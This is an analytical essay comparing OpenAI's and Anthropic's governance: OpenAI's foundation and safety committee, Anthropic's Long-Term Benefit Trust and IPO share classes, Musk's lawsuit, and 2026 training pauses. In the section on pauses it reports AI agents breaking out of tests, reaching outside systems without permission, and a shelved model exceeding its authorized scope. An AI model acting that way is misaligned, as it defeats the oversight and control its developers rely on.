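California can take a dispute over these terms to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement alone. The attorneys general can also act if the Foundation's directors neglect their duty to the mission. Not For Private Gain gives the example of a safety committee that allows a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons. These powers are an advantage over an ordinary PBC, where nobody outside the company can sue to enforce the public benefit.

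The arrangement has some gaps. The attorneys general supervise the Foundation more than the company, so they would usually have to show that the Foundation failed to use its powers. They would need to know why the safety committee approved a release, but the agreement doesn't require the committee to record its reasons. The document that defines the committee's powers is not public. California is entitled to notice of major changes, but the agreement gives it no veto, so the state would have to persuade a court to stop them. The Foundation's control also lasts only as long as it keeps the Class N shares, and its board decides whether to give them up.

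OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival close to building AGI also remains in place, but only in a document of principles. Not For Private Gain notes that the promise would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding.

Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general will have the determination, means or political influence to protect the mission. But the two offices got OpenAI to abandon its plan to end the nonprofit's control when major investors wanted a simpler structure. They will probably find it harder to keep up that attention for years than during one conspicuous transaction.

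### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, dropped the case in June and filed a similar one in August. He claimed OpenAI had broken the charitable trust under which he gave his $38 million, that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves at his expense, and that Microsoft had helped. He asked for $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal. After the attorneys general accepted the restructuring, his lawyer Marc Toberoff said they could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct", as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

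The trial, in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The finding was only advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims. Musk had three years to sue, so a case filed in August 2024 could not rest on harm he suffered before August 2021, when the for-profit company was already two years old.

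Because the court found that Musk had sued too late, it did not rule on whether his donations created a trust that OpenAI had to honour, or whether building a business for investors broke that trust. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit company. Coates said it had generated about $200 billion for the nonprofit, which is close to 26% of the $852 billion at which investors valued OpenAI by then. That is a good answer to the charge that the nonprofit lost money, but it could have gained that much and still neglected its purpose.

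The attorneys general did not settle the question either. They agreed not to object to the 2025 restructuring, and California expressly reserved all its rights. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. An appeal would probably focus on the time limit, so winning might only get him another trial.

The verdict removed an obstacle to listing OpenAI's shares, which CBS News expected later in 2026. A listing would also lower the stake shareholders need to sue over how directors balance the mission and profit, from about $17 billion, at a valuation of $852 billion, to $2 million. Shareholders who think OpenAI neglects its mission could sue, and so could those who think it gives up too much profit. Delaware's safe harbor would make it hard for either group to win, and the charter makes it even harder for the second group to win a case about safety.

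### Why did the board lose?

Critics usually say that guardians do too little. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argues that OpenAI has clearly functioned as a for-profit business since at least November 2023. Robert Weissman, of the same consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory" because there is no evidence that it ever imposed its values on the business. This overlooks the dismissal, which was at least an attempt to use that control. But the attempt failed, which supports his wider point, and the new directors had seen what happened to the ones they replaced.

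Fried and Reiter think the board did too much. They say it nearly wiped out the investors and damaged its mission, because Altman stayed while Sutskever, Murati and other researchers who seemed most concerned about safety eventually left to start competing companies. They doubt that directors who answered to investors would have caused such a crisis.

The danger to investors was real but passed quickly, and three months later a share sale valued OpenAI at $80 billion. The damage to the mission is harder to establish. Sutskever and Murati had both signed the letter asking for Altman's return, and they might have left in time anyway, since researchers of their standing could easily raise money for their own companies. Fried and Reiter also accept that the directors may have had reasons other than safety. If Altman had misled them, keeping him would also have done harm, because the board could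 not have overseen safety without being able to rely on what its chief executive told it.

Another explanation is that the directors were poorly informed and acted before finding allies, and might otherwise have succeeded. They learned of their company's most important product after its release. They gave the public no evidence for their complaint, warned their largest investor only at the last moment, and within three days lost the support of their interim chief executive and a fellow director. If the board had first won over senior researchers and been able to show staff what Altman had done, far fewer employees might have signed the letter against it.

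This explanation seems to fit the events best, but preparation would not have removed the underlying problem. McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (2024) that for-profit rivals can attract a nonprofit's engineers with better pay or faster progress. Even if the board had been well prepared, Microsoft could have made OpenAI's staff the same offer. Fewer of them might have accepted it, but losing even a few of its best researchers would have seriously harmed OpenAI.

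The explanations are partly compatible, since a board can make a rash decision, carry it out badly and then become timid. Different evidence would bear on each of them:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The board does too little | The safety committee approves everything managers want to release | The committee stops a release that managers wanted |
| The board did too much | Researchers left, or safety work shrank, because of the dismissal | They had already planned to leave, or rivals cut safety work just as much |
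| The board lacked information and allies | Staff who later saw its reasons say they would not have signed | A board that prepares well and explains itself meets the same revolt |

Knowing how signatures varied with the value of people's shares would also help. If the few who refused to sign were mostly new employees with little equity, money probably mattered a great deal, but if they mostly worked on safety, beliefs about the mission probably mattered more.

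The present structure addresses some of the weaknesses that 2023 exposed. Kolter must receive everything the company's directors regularly see, plus any other safety information they get, so he should be harder to surprise. The attorneys general could be useful allies. The safety committee can also stop a single model without deciding who runs the company, and employees have less reason to revolt over a delay than over the loss of their chief executive. But part-time directors cannot check the work of thousands of people unless the committee has its own expert staff, which Not For Private Gain has asked for. Employees still own shares, now without a cap, and can still leave for a competitor.

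Fried and Reiter expect the new directors to be more restrained for now, partly because rivals have caught up, so a halt at OpenAI would protect the public less. They think the risk of another crisis will grow over time, because the directors choose their successors and nobody can predict what those successors will want. Records of who decided on OpenAI's 2026 training pauses and shelved release would be especially useful, because they could show whether the committee overruled the managers or merely agreed with them.

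## How does Anthropic's structure work, and has it been tested?

While OpenAI's staff were threatening to leave in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients were asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Anthropic's seven founders, who had all worked at OpenAI, had chosen a different kind of guardian for the company's mission. These guardians elect directors but do not sit on the board, have no stake in the profits, and could lose their powers if enough shareholders voted to take them away.

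### The design of 2023

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, explains that the founders thought AI might soon become immensely powerful, that the law did not yet constrain its developers much, and that a company could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. The structure therefore had to commit the company to safety and still attract investors.

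Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), and its charter gives its purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. To keep investors from electing the whole board, Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds Class T stock that lets it elect some of the directors. The trust began with one seat out of five. Fried and Reiter, who studied the charter, report that it would get a second seat by May 2026 and a third by May 2027, or sooner if the company raised $5 billion and $6 billion, respectively. Anthropic raised far more than that well before the deadlines. The board later grew to seven seats, four of which the trust can fill.

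Most trusts exist to benefit particular people, such as the founder's children. Anthropic's is a "purpose trust", which Delaware allows, and it has the same purpose as the company, so the trustees must consider profit and the people the company affects as well as the mission. Fried and Reiter point out that the trustees and the directors they choose are always allowed to put investors' interests first, even on questions of safety, where OpenAI's charter forbids it.

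Anthropic chose the first five trustees. Serving trustees have since chosen new ones after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Each term lasts one year, so trustees must regularly satisfy their colleagues. They can ask the company for information, although it may refuse in order to protect customers' secrets or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. The company can enforce the trust's terms in court, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Morley and colleagues don't mention anyone who could enforce the terms on the public's behalf, as the attorneys general can at OpenAI.

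Anthropic's trust has one clear advantage over the OpenAI Foundation, because it loses nothing if Anthropic's value falls. The foundation has a large shareholding in OpenAI, so delays are expensive for it.

### The shareholders' override

The 2023 design let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Morley and his co-authors call this a "failsafe", while Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch". The required majority would rise over time because the founders expected more powerful technology to call for a firmer commitment.

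Anthropic did not announce how large the majority had to be. A forum post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, complained that the company had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything its shareholders disliked. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported a threshold of 85% of shareholders' votes, according to the Taiwanese newspaper UDN's *領航者經營思維／美AI雙雄布局上市 商業與安全拉鋸*. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* dates the 85% rule to November 2025. The site's entry for the earlier rule lists 75% as one of two possible routes. An AI model checked both entries, so the dates are less certain than the 85% figure.

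Overriding the trust takes 85% of the votes, so anyone who can gather more than 15% can block it. Fried and Reiter put each founder's stake at slightly under 2% in February 2026, or about 13% for all seven. Some of the other stock carried no votes. If a fifth of the company's shares were nonvoting, the founders held about 16% of the votes, enough to block an override by themselves. To override the trust, investors therefore probably needed either the support of at least one founder or near-unanimity among themselves.

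Investors had a second protection before the listing. Certain board decisions needed the support of a director chosen by preferred shareholders, or of at least 61% of the directors. Four of seven directors is only 57%, so the trust's directors could not pass these measures alone. Fried and Reiter could not tell how much this protection mattered, because the agreement specifying the decisions was private.

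Fried and Reiter think the override makes a crisis like OpenAI's much less likely, because directors who know that investors can remove them will be careful about imposing large losses. They accept that it also weakens the trust and makes the guardians more likely to do too little. But they do not expect investors to use the override when humanity is really in danger, and think even investors who wanted to might fear how the public or the government would react. Fortune (2026) reports that they consider Anthropic the better model, though not because it has resolved the conflict between profit and mission.

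This is reassuring only if investors recognize the danger. Suppose the trustees think a model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, while investors think the chance is 0.1%. The investors could sincerely consider a long delay unreasonable and vote to remove the people responsible for it. Such disagreements are the main reason to have independent guardians, and investors have a financial reason to prefer the lower estimate.

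The override also wouldn't have decided the dispute at OpenAI, where the board gave in to its staff, not to a shareholder vote. Anthropic's staff also own shares and could easily find work elsewhere, so Israel's assurance seems too strong. At most, an orderly way to remove the guardians gives investors less reason to encourage a revolt.

### What changed with the listing

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. It published a version in October, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Reuters, in an article carried by KSL, reported an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, which would make Anthropic by far the most valuable public benefit corporation.

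The company reorganized its stock for the occasion. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describe five classes:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and founders through their ordinary holdings | One per share | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, which holds a single share | 50.1% of the total on general matters | None |
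| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a single share | Elects and removes Class T directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | None |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | Generally none | Yes |

Class F is the most important addition. The founders needed it because they own so little of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* puts chief executive Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%. The Class F share always carries 50.1% of general votes, however many new shares the company issues. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it, so while all seven remain, any four can outvote all outside shareholders combined.

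Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relays a report that the arrangement lasts only as long as three founders keep a minimum number of shares. Once the Class F share is gone, directors will serve three-year terms, and about a third will stand for election each year. These staggered terms would slow a hostile bidder but also make it harder for shareholders to replace a poor board.

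Founder control makes the form of amoral drift that Hart and Zingales described less likely, because each founder's vote could easily decide the outcome. If six founders are each equally likely to vote for or against a merger, the seventh decides the outcome 31% of the time. A founder therefore has to take responsibility for the result in a way that one shareholder among a thousand does not.

The founders still have a great deal of money at stake. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% of the company is worth $30 billion, and its owner would lose $3 billion if a safety delay cut the valuation by a tenth. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens the incentive to hurry but doesn't remove it. The owner would still personally lose $600 million, and the causes the founders support would lose the rest.

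### Who can remove whom

Accounts seem to conflict on how many directors of the new board the trust controls. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the trust can appoint and remove four of the seven. But Ortutay (2026) reports in the Associated Press article *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the trust directly elects only three. The trust nominates a fourth, but can appoint or remove that person only if the board's nominating committee agrees, and the founders will probably control that committee.

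These accounts can both be right. The prospectus describes the trust as electing a majority of the board, but with the qualification that it "generally" has this power. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October version, also found that one of the trust's seats was "trickier" than the others. Ortutay's more detailed version is therefore probably the better guide to who has power in practice:

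| Position | Who chooses | Who can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Three directors | The trust | The trust |
| Three directors | Shareholders, with the founders casting most of the votes | Shareholders, on the same terms |
| Seventh director | The trust, with the nominating committee's consent | The trust, with the committee's consent |
| Chief executive | The board | The board |
| Trustees | The trustees already serving | The other trustees, who can decline to renew a one-year term |

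Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to fill the nominating committee, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board. The committee limits the trust's power, and Anthropic has used the exemption to give a seat on it to Daniela Amodei, the company's president and one of its founders.

If the trustees lost confidence in Dario Amodei, they could not dismiss him themselves, but they could fill their three board seats with people who want him to go. Those directors would need a fourth vote, either from the seventh director or from one of the directors the founders elected. If the seventh director and the founders' directors all supported him, he would keep his job, and the trustees could not replace the seventh director without the committee. If the seventh seat were empty, a three-to-three vote would also leave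 him in place.

The trust is better placed to block a proposal than to pass one. Its three directors could defeat anything that needed the board's approval while the seventh seat was empty, and would need only one other director's vote to do so once it was filled. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that trustees who disagreed with the directors would have to remove them and "may not be able to remove a majority."

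The founders cannot vote out the trust's directors either, but together with the employees they may be able to overrule the trust itself. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus this way, though he does not say how large a vote this would take. The Financial Times had warned that the 85% threshold might change with the listing, and it is unclear whether any version of it survived. Stokel-Walker reports only that changing the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties.

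If Mowshowitz is right, Fried and Reiter's analysis needs updating. The clause they studied protected investors from the trustees, but the new one would mainly protect the founders, because outside investors could not use it without them. Investors could no longer hope to remove unreasonable trustees by themselves, and managers would have power over the trust that is supposed to supervise them.

The employees' role is less worrying than *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggested when it warned that staff with valuable shares would push a company toward profit. According to Mowshowitz, employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. An employee who has pledged $8 million of a $10 million holding would have about four times as many votes as a colleague who has pledged $2 million of an equal holding, and would personally gain much less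 from a higher share price. Employees who give away their shares may also have other attitudes in common, including loyalty to the founders.

### Can anyone stop a model release?

Anthropic's board can stop a release, since any board can overrule its managers, but no rule requires managers to ask it first. Stokel-Walker found the prospectus unclear about who makes the final decision to release a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board on that decision.

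Anthropic tells the trustees about major steps in advance, including new models, but this does not give them a veto. The charter that Fried and Reiter studied entitled the trust to only five days' notice of certain major transactions. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. At OpenAI, the Foundation's safety committee has written authority to halt a release.

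Suppose Anthropic's trustees hear about a launch ten days ahead and think it is unsafe. They can object to the managers, and they can ask the board to order a delay, which takes four votes if all seven directors are present. If the three directors the trustees chose disagree with them, the trustees first have to find replacements. If those three agree but the other four do not, the launch goes ahead. The trustees could resign in protest, which would embarrass a company known for its concern about safety, but they don't need a special share to do that.

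There is a reasonable case for having the trustees choose directors and leave decisions to them. Part-time trustees know less about a model than the people who built it, and Ben & Jerry's shows the trouble that can follow when guardians intervene directly in the business. Choosing good directors is a more modest task, but the design works only if the trustees choose people who will examine the evidence for themselves. Frazier calls the selection of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

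Critics doubt that the trustees have the right expertise. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was one of the first five trustees but later left, and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. In January 2026 the trust had three members: Neil Buddy Shah, a global health leader who now chairs it, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Richard Fontaine. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes a wider role for the trust, with trustees who know about national security, public policy and social enterprise as well as safety. That mix seems sensible for choosing directors, but less so for judging whether a particular model is dangerous.

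### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests in the "short, medium or long-term", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It also warns that it might delay or abandon business opportunities for its mission. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, the company also says that the trust and the founders may have different interests from other shareholders, and that it knows of no direct precedent among public companies.

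Companies fill prospectuses with warnings so that investors cannot later claim ignorance, and a warning that profits might suffer is easy to make. Google put its motto, "Don't be evil", in its 2004 prospectus, but the motto did not bind the company. Anthropic's warning still partly answers Friedman, because people who bought its shares after reading that it might sacrifice returns have much less reason to complain that managers are spending their money without permission.

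Other parts of the prospectus suggest that Anthropic does not expect to sacrifice much. The company lists drifting from its mission as a business risk because this could damage the culture it credits for its success, according to Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, an article on a Greek business site. This presents the mission as helping the company make money, much as Edmans would. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic played down the dangers of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. He also reports that the company's main plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to.

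Anthropic's contracts also limit how long it could afford to pause. The Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, reports that Anthropic owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and cannot cancel most of it. That is $45 billion to $64 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue is growing quickly and reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $67 billion at an annual rate. It also had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, so it could survive a pause of several months. But a pause of a year or more would be very expensive, regardless of the trustees' views.

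The listing has also made it easier for shareholders to sue over how the directors balance profit and mission. They now need a stake of $2 million, down from about $19 billion at May's private valuation of $965 billion.

### A quiet record

Most of what outsiders know about the trust's work comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times in September 2026. According to UDN's summary, the trustees met weekly, saw managers at most once every two weeks, regularly attended board meetings, and discussed major issues with the founders. One person who knew how the trust operated said it had drawn no red lines and had not yet made a major trade-off between profit and the mission. Its role was still mainly advisory.

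This record doesn't show how much influence the trust has. The trustees may have changed decisions in private before they turned into conflicts, or they may have had no influence at all. Anthropic's managers may also have resolved any serious conflicts between profit and safety themselves. Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever kept their disputes private for about twenty years, so a few quiet years at Anthropic are very little evidence of how either side would behave in a crisis.

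Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when serving the public becomes costly. Outsiders could learn about the trustees' influence sooner if Anthropic published their advice on past decisions, such as its February 2026 decision to drop its pledge to pause. If the trustees objected and the company changed its plans, that would suggest they have real influence, whereas if it went ahead anyway, their advice was independent but not very powerful.

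Gadinis expects the listing itself to help, because investors will ask questions and the company will want to keep their trust. Investors will probably get good answers about revenue and legal risks, but they have less reason to ask about harm to other people, and nobody has to tell them what the trustees said before a launch.

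## Do AI companies with a public-benefit structure act differently from the others?

Alphabet (which owns Google), Meta and xAI compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, but none of the three has a legal duty to weigh a public benefit against its shareholders' returns. If OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust make a difference, those two companies should sometimes give up money or time when the others would not. In 2026 they gave up some of both. But Meta also delayed a model, and most of these decisions made some commercial sense.

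### The companies without a public-benefit structure

Alphabet and Meta have always been ordinary for-profit companies, but sources conflict about the legal status of Elon Musk's xAI. According to the most detailed history, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, xAI incorporated in Nevada as an ordinary company in March 2023. It became a benefit corporation (Nevada's version of a PBC) a month later and gave up that status in May 2024. xAI still described itself in court as a benefit corporation when it sued OpenAI that November, and again in May 2025. Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* also calls xAI a PBC and uses it as an example of "ethics-washing".

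xAI therefore had the status for only about 13 months. If the company could go on claiming it for a year after giving it up, the status probably had little effect on how people there worked.

These three companies are not typical examples of shareholder control either. Whitehead explains in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future* that the founders of Alphabet and Meta kept control of the votes while owning a minority of the shares. Musk has merged xAI into SpaceX, where he and other insiders hold shares with ten votes each. These founders could sacrifice profit for safety, and outside investors could do little about it.

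Google could also have had a public-benefit structure. It bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years asking for an independent legal structure, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year. DeepMind's founders were negotiating after the sale, with an owner that had little reason to agree. By contrast, the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic designed their structures while they still controlled their companies, and Ben & Jerry's got its unusual board as a condition of its sale.

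### What the companies gave up

Most of the 2026 pauses came after AI agents had broken out of tests or reached outside computer systems without permission. These are the main decisions from 2025 and 2026 in which safety or the mission seemed to conflict with money or speed:

| Decision | What the company gave up | For how long | Who decided | Could profit alone explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
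| OpenAI keeps nonprofit control, May 2025 | A simpler structure that major investors wanted | Still in force | The nonprofit's board, after talks with two attorneys general | Yes, it avoided a legal fight |
| Anthropic holds back Mythos, February to June 2026 | Much of a lead of several months, by its own account | About four months | Anthropic; no known role for the trust | Partly |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, February 2026 | A safety commitment, not profit | No sign of a return | Anthropic; the trustees' view is unknown | Yes |
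| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, early 2026 | Military business | Unclear | Anthropic; no known role for the trust | Only with difficulty |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August 2026 | Progress on its latest models | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | OpenAI; the safety committee's role is unknown | Yes |
| OpenAI pauses more training and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | An October release | A newer model was out by early December | OpenAI; the safety committee's role is unknown | Yes |
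| Meta delays a Muse model, by September 2026 | An earlier launch | Not disclosed | Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls | Yes |
| Anthropic delays training its next model, announced to the public in November 2026 | Time in the race | At least six weeks | Anthropic; no known role for the trust | Probably |

Anthropic's dropped safety pledge is the clearest case of a public-benefit company moving towards its commercial interest. The company had promised to stop developing more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that it had abandoned this promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. There is a safety argument for this, since a lab that pauses may lose to a less careful rival, but a company that cared only about money would have made the same change.

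Nine months later, Anthropic announced a training delay anyway, which *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November. Dario Amodei writes in the essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic had separately paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks in the summer.

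Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* makes several good points about the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume. The company kept releasing products, including two new models ten days before its shares began trading. It had also told investors about the delay in its October prospectus, which listed it as a business risk. That disclosure slightly supports Anthropic's account, because a false statement in a prospectus could bring legal trouble. The delay was probably real, though its exact length is hard to check.

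OpenAI's pauses were shorter or less clearly defined. In August it stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The Press Trust of India reported that in late September OpenAI paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. Reuters then relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra was available by early December, so OpenAI's customers waited about two months at most for a newer model than the one it shelved.

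Mark Zuckerberg cited safety and security when he disclosed Meta's delay, according to ETV Bharat, but he also suggested the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Google and xAI do not seem to have announced a comparable pause. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Amodei's proposals, says Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google had shelved an earlier model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, but it isn't clear that safety was the reason.

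### Could profit explain the pauses?

A board that cared only about returns could reasonably approve an expensive delay. Suppose Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion and a six-week delay costs its shareholders $5 billion. The delay pays for itself if it makes a disaster that would destroy the company a third of a percentage point less likely. The theft of its best model, or a serious accident that led governments to shut the company down, might do that much damage.

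Investors did not seem to mind the essay. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day it came out, although index funds were also due to buy the stock that day.

The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is even easier to explain commercially. Businesses use AI agents to work on their computer systems, and few would want one that exceeds its instructions. An ordinary software company would also delay a product with that fault.

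We would learn more from longer pauses. At the same weekly cost, a year-long pause would cost Anthropic's shareholders about $43 billion, and would have to reduce the risk to the company by nearly three percentage points to pay for itself. If the company expected a smaller reduction than that but paused for a year anyway because the danger to other people was large, profit would not explain the decision. None of the pauses in the table lasted close to a year.

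Anthropic's handling of Mythos is a stronger candidate. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws, so in April Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organizations. Amodei later said that the company had probably given up a significant part of its lead by holding the model back from February to June. The profit motive can also explain part of this decision, since a company that gave criminals a powerful hacking tool could face lawsuits and new restrictions. But four months is a long delay when, by Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

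### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department then banned the company. The refusal is harder to attribute to profit than any of the pauses, because the government punished Anthropic for it.

Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, who also studied Novo Nordisk, think corporate structure helps explain the refusal. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), they distinguish companies that pursue a social mission through their business from companies that earn money for a charity to spend. They put Anthropic in the first group. They argue that OpenAI moved to the second in 2025, when its foundation committed $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI. OpenAI can present a military contract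 as a way to fund cures for diseases, while Anthropic has to defend the contract itself as good for AI safety.

This is a plausible account of how the two companies might justify a contract, but it doesn't show that the structure produced the decision. There is no public sign that Anthropic's trust took part. OpenAI also negotiated with the Pentagon over safety limits. An ordinary company can also turn down military work, as Google did in 2018 when it decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of employees protested.

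Anthropic did not refuse military work in general. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* cites media reports that the government used Anthropic's technology in operations in Venezuela and Iran. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) says that when a journalist asked Amodei about a reported link to a strike on an Iranian girls' school, he said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that even such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines, because a person made the final decision. Anthropic gave something up by refusing, but the limits it protected were fairly narrow.

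### Do they all choose money in the end?

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute research group, examines whether these structures affect how companies act. Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, compares what Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have done with what their legal structures would lead us to expect. The three make similar promises to benefit humanity under different structures, and OpenAI has changed its structure twice, so she can compare the companies with each other and over time.

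She concludes that all three companies eventually follow the market, "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest," because building AI costs so much that they have to keep raising money. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. *Coming Soon* (2026), an abstract by Lévesque, adds that stock market listings will weaken the companies' missions further, although they also give activist shareholders a way to influence the companies.

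Because of the word "any", a single exception would disprove this conclusion, and the Pentagon dispute looks like one. Holding back Mythos may be another. Lévesque could reply that both decisions protected Anthropic's reputation and its ability to recruit, and so served its long-term financial interest. That may be true, but if every sacrifice can be explained this way, no decision could count against her conclusion.

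Her narrower claim, that corporate structure alone doesn't force companies to serve their missions, fits the table much better. OpenAI's nonprofit board made one of the eight decisions, under pressure from two attorneys general. In the other seven, nobody has shown that a trust, foundation or safety committee made managers act against their wishes. Stokel-Walker reports that OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, although the safety committee can overrule that decision.

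Both companies have also done things that are hard to reconcile with their missions. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a draft federal law that Anthropic circulated privately. It would have let the government halt the training of a dangerous model only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded one court in Washington that the risk was imminent, and each order would have expired after 45 days. It would also have stopped states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, and the company said it would rewrite the section on state laws. Wiblin accepts that Anthropic had reason to fear giving wide powers to a hostile administration. But the draft would have left the company a great deal of freedom, which is what we would expect an ordinary company to ask for.

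Wiblin also criticizes OpenAI for dismissing three safety researchers at the same time and giving each a different, weak reason. OpenAI later said there had been a more serious breach of trust, and the Wall Street Journal traced the dismissals to an investigation of leaks. Without knowing what the researchers did, we can't tell whether OpenAI was punishing them for their concern about safety.

Jacob Coxon spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. When he resigned from Anthropic, he said neither company was acting responsibly. Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, see his account as an example of how the AI race keeps even a worried company from slowing down. His experience supports Lévesque's view, but he did not say Google or Meta was any better.

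### What the safety index measures

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives a more systematic comparison. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They relied mainly on public policies, research and news reports, plus a questionnaire that five of the companies completed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The July 2026 edition gave these grades to the five companies compared here:

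| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two public benefit corporations, came first and second in the 2026 AI Safety Index. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports overall scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, which is part of an ordinary company. OpenAI therefore scored closer to Google DeepMind than to Anthropic. If structure were the main cause of good conduct, we would expect a larger gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

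Some of the difference may also come from the index's method. The institute has collected information on each company's legal structure as evidence, so Anthropic may have earned credit for having a trust whether or not the trust changed anything. But this doesn't seem to explain its lead. Without governance, Anthropic's other five grades average about 2.5, compared with 2.1 for OpenAI and 2.0 for Google.

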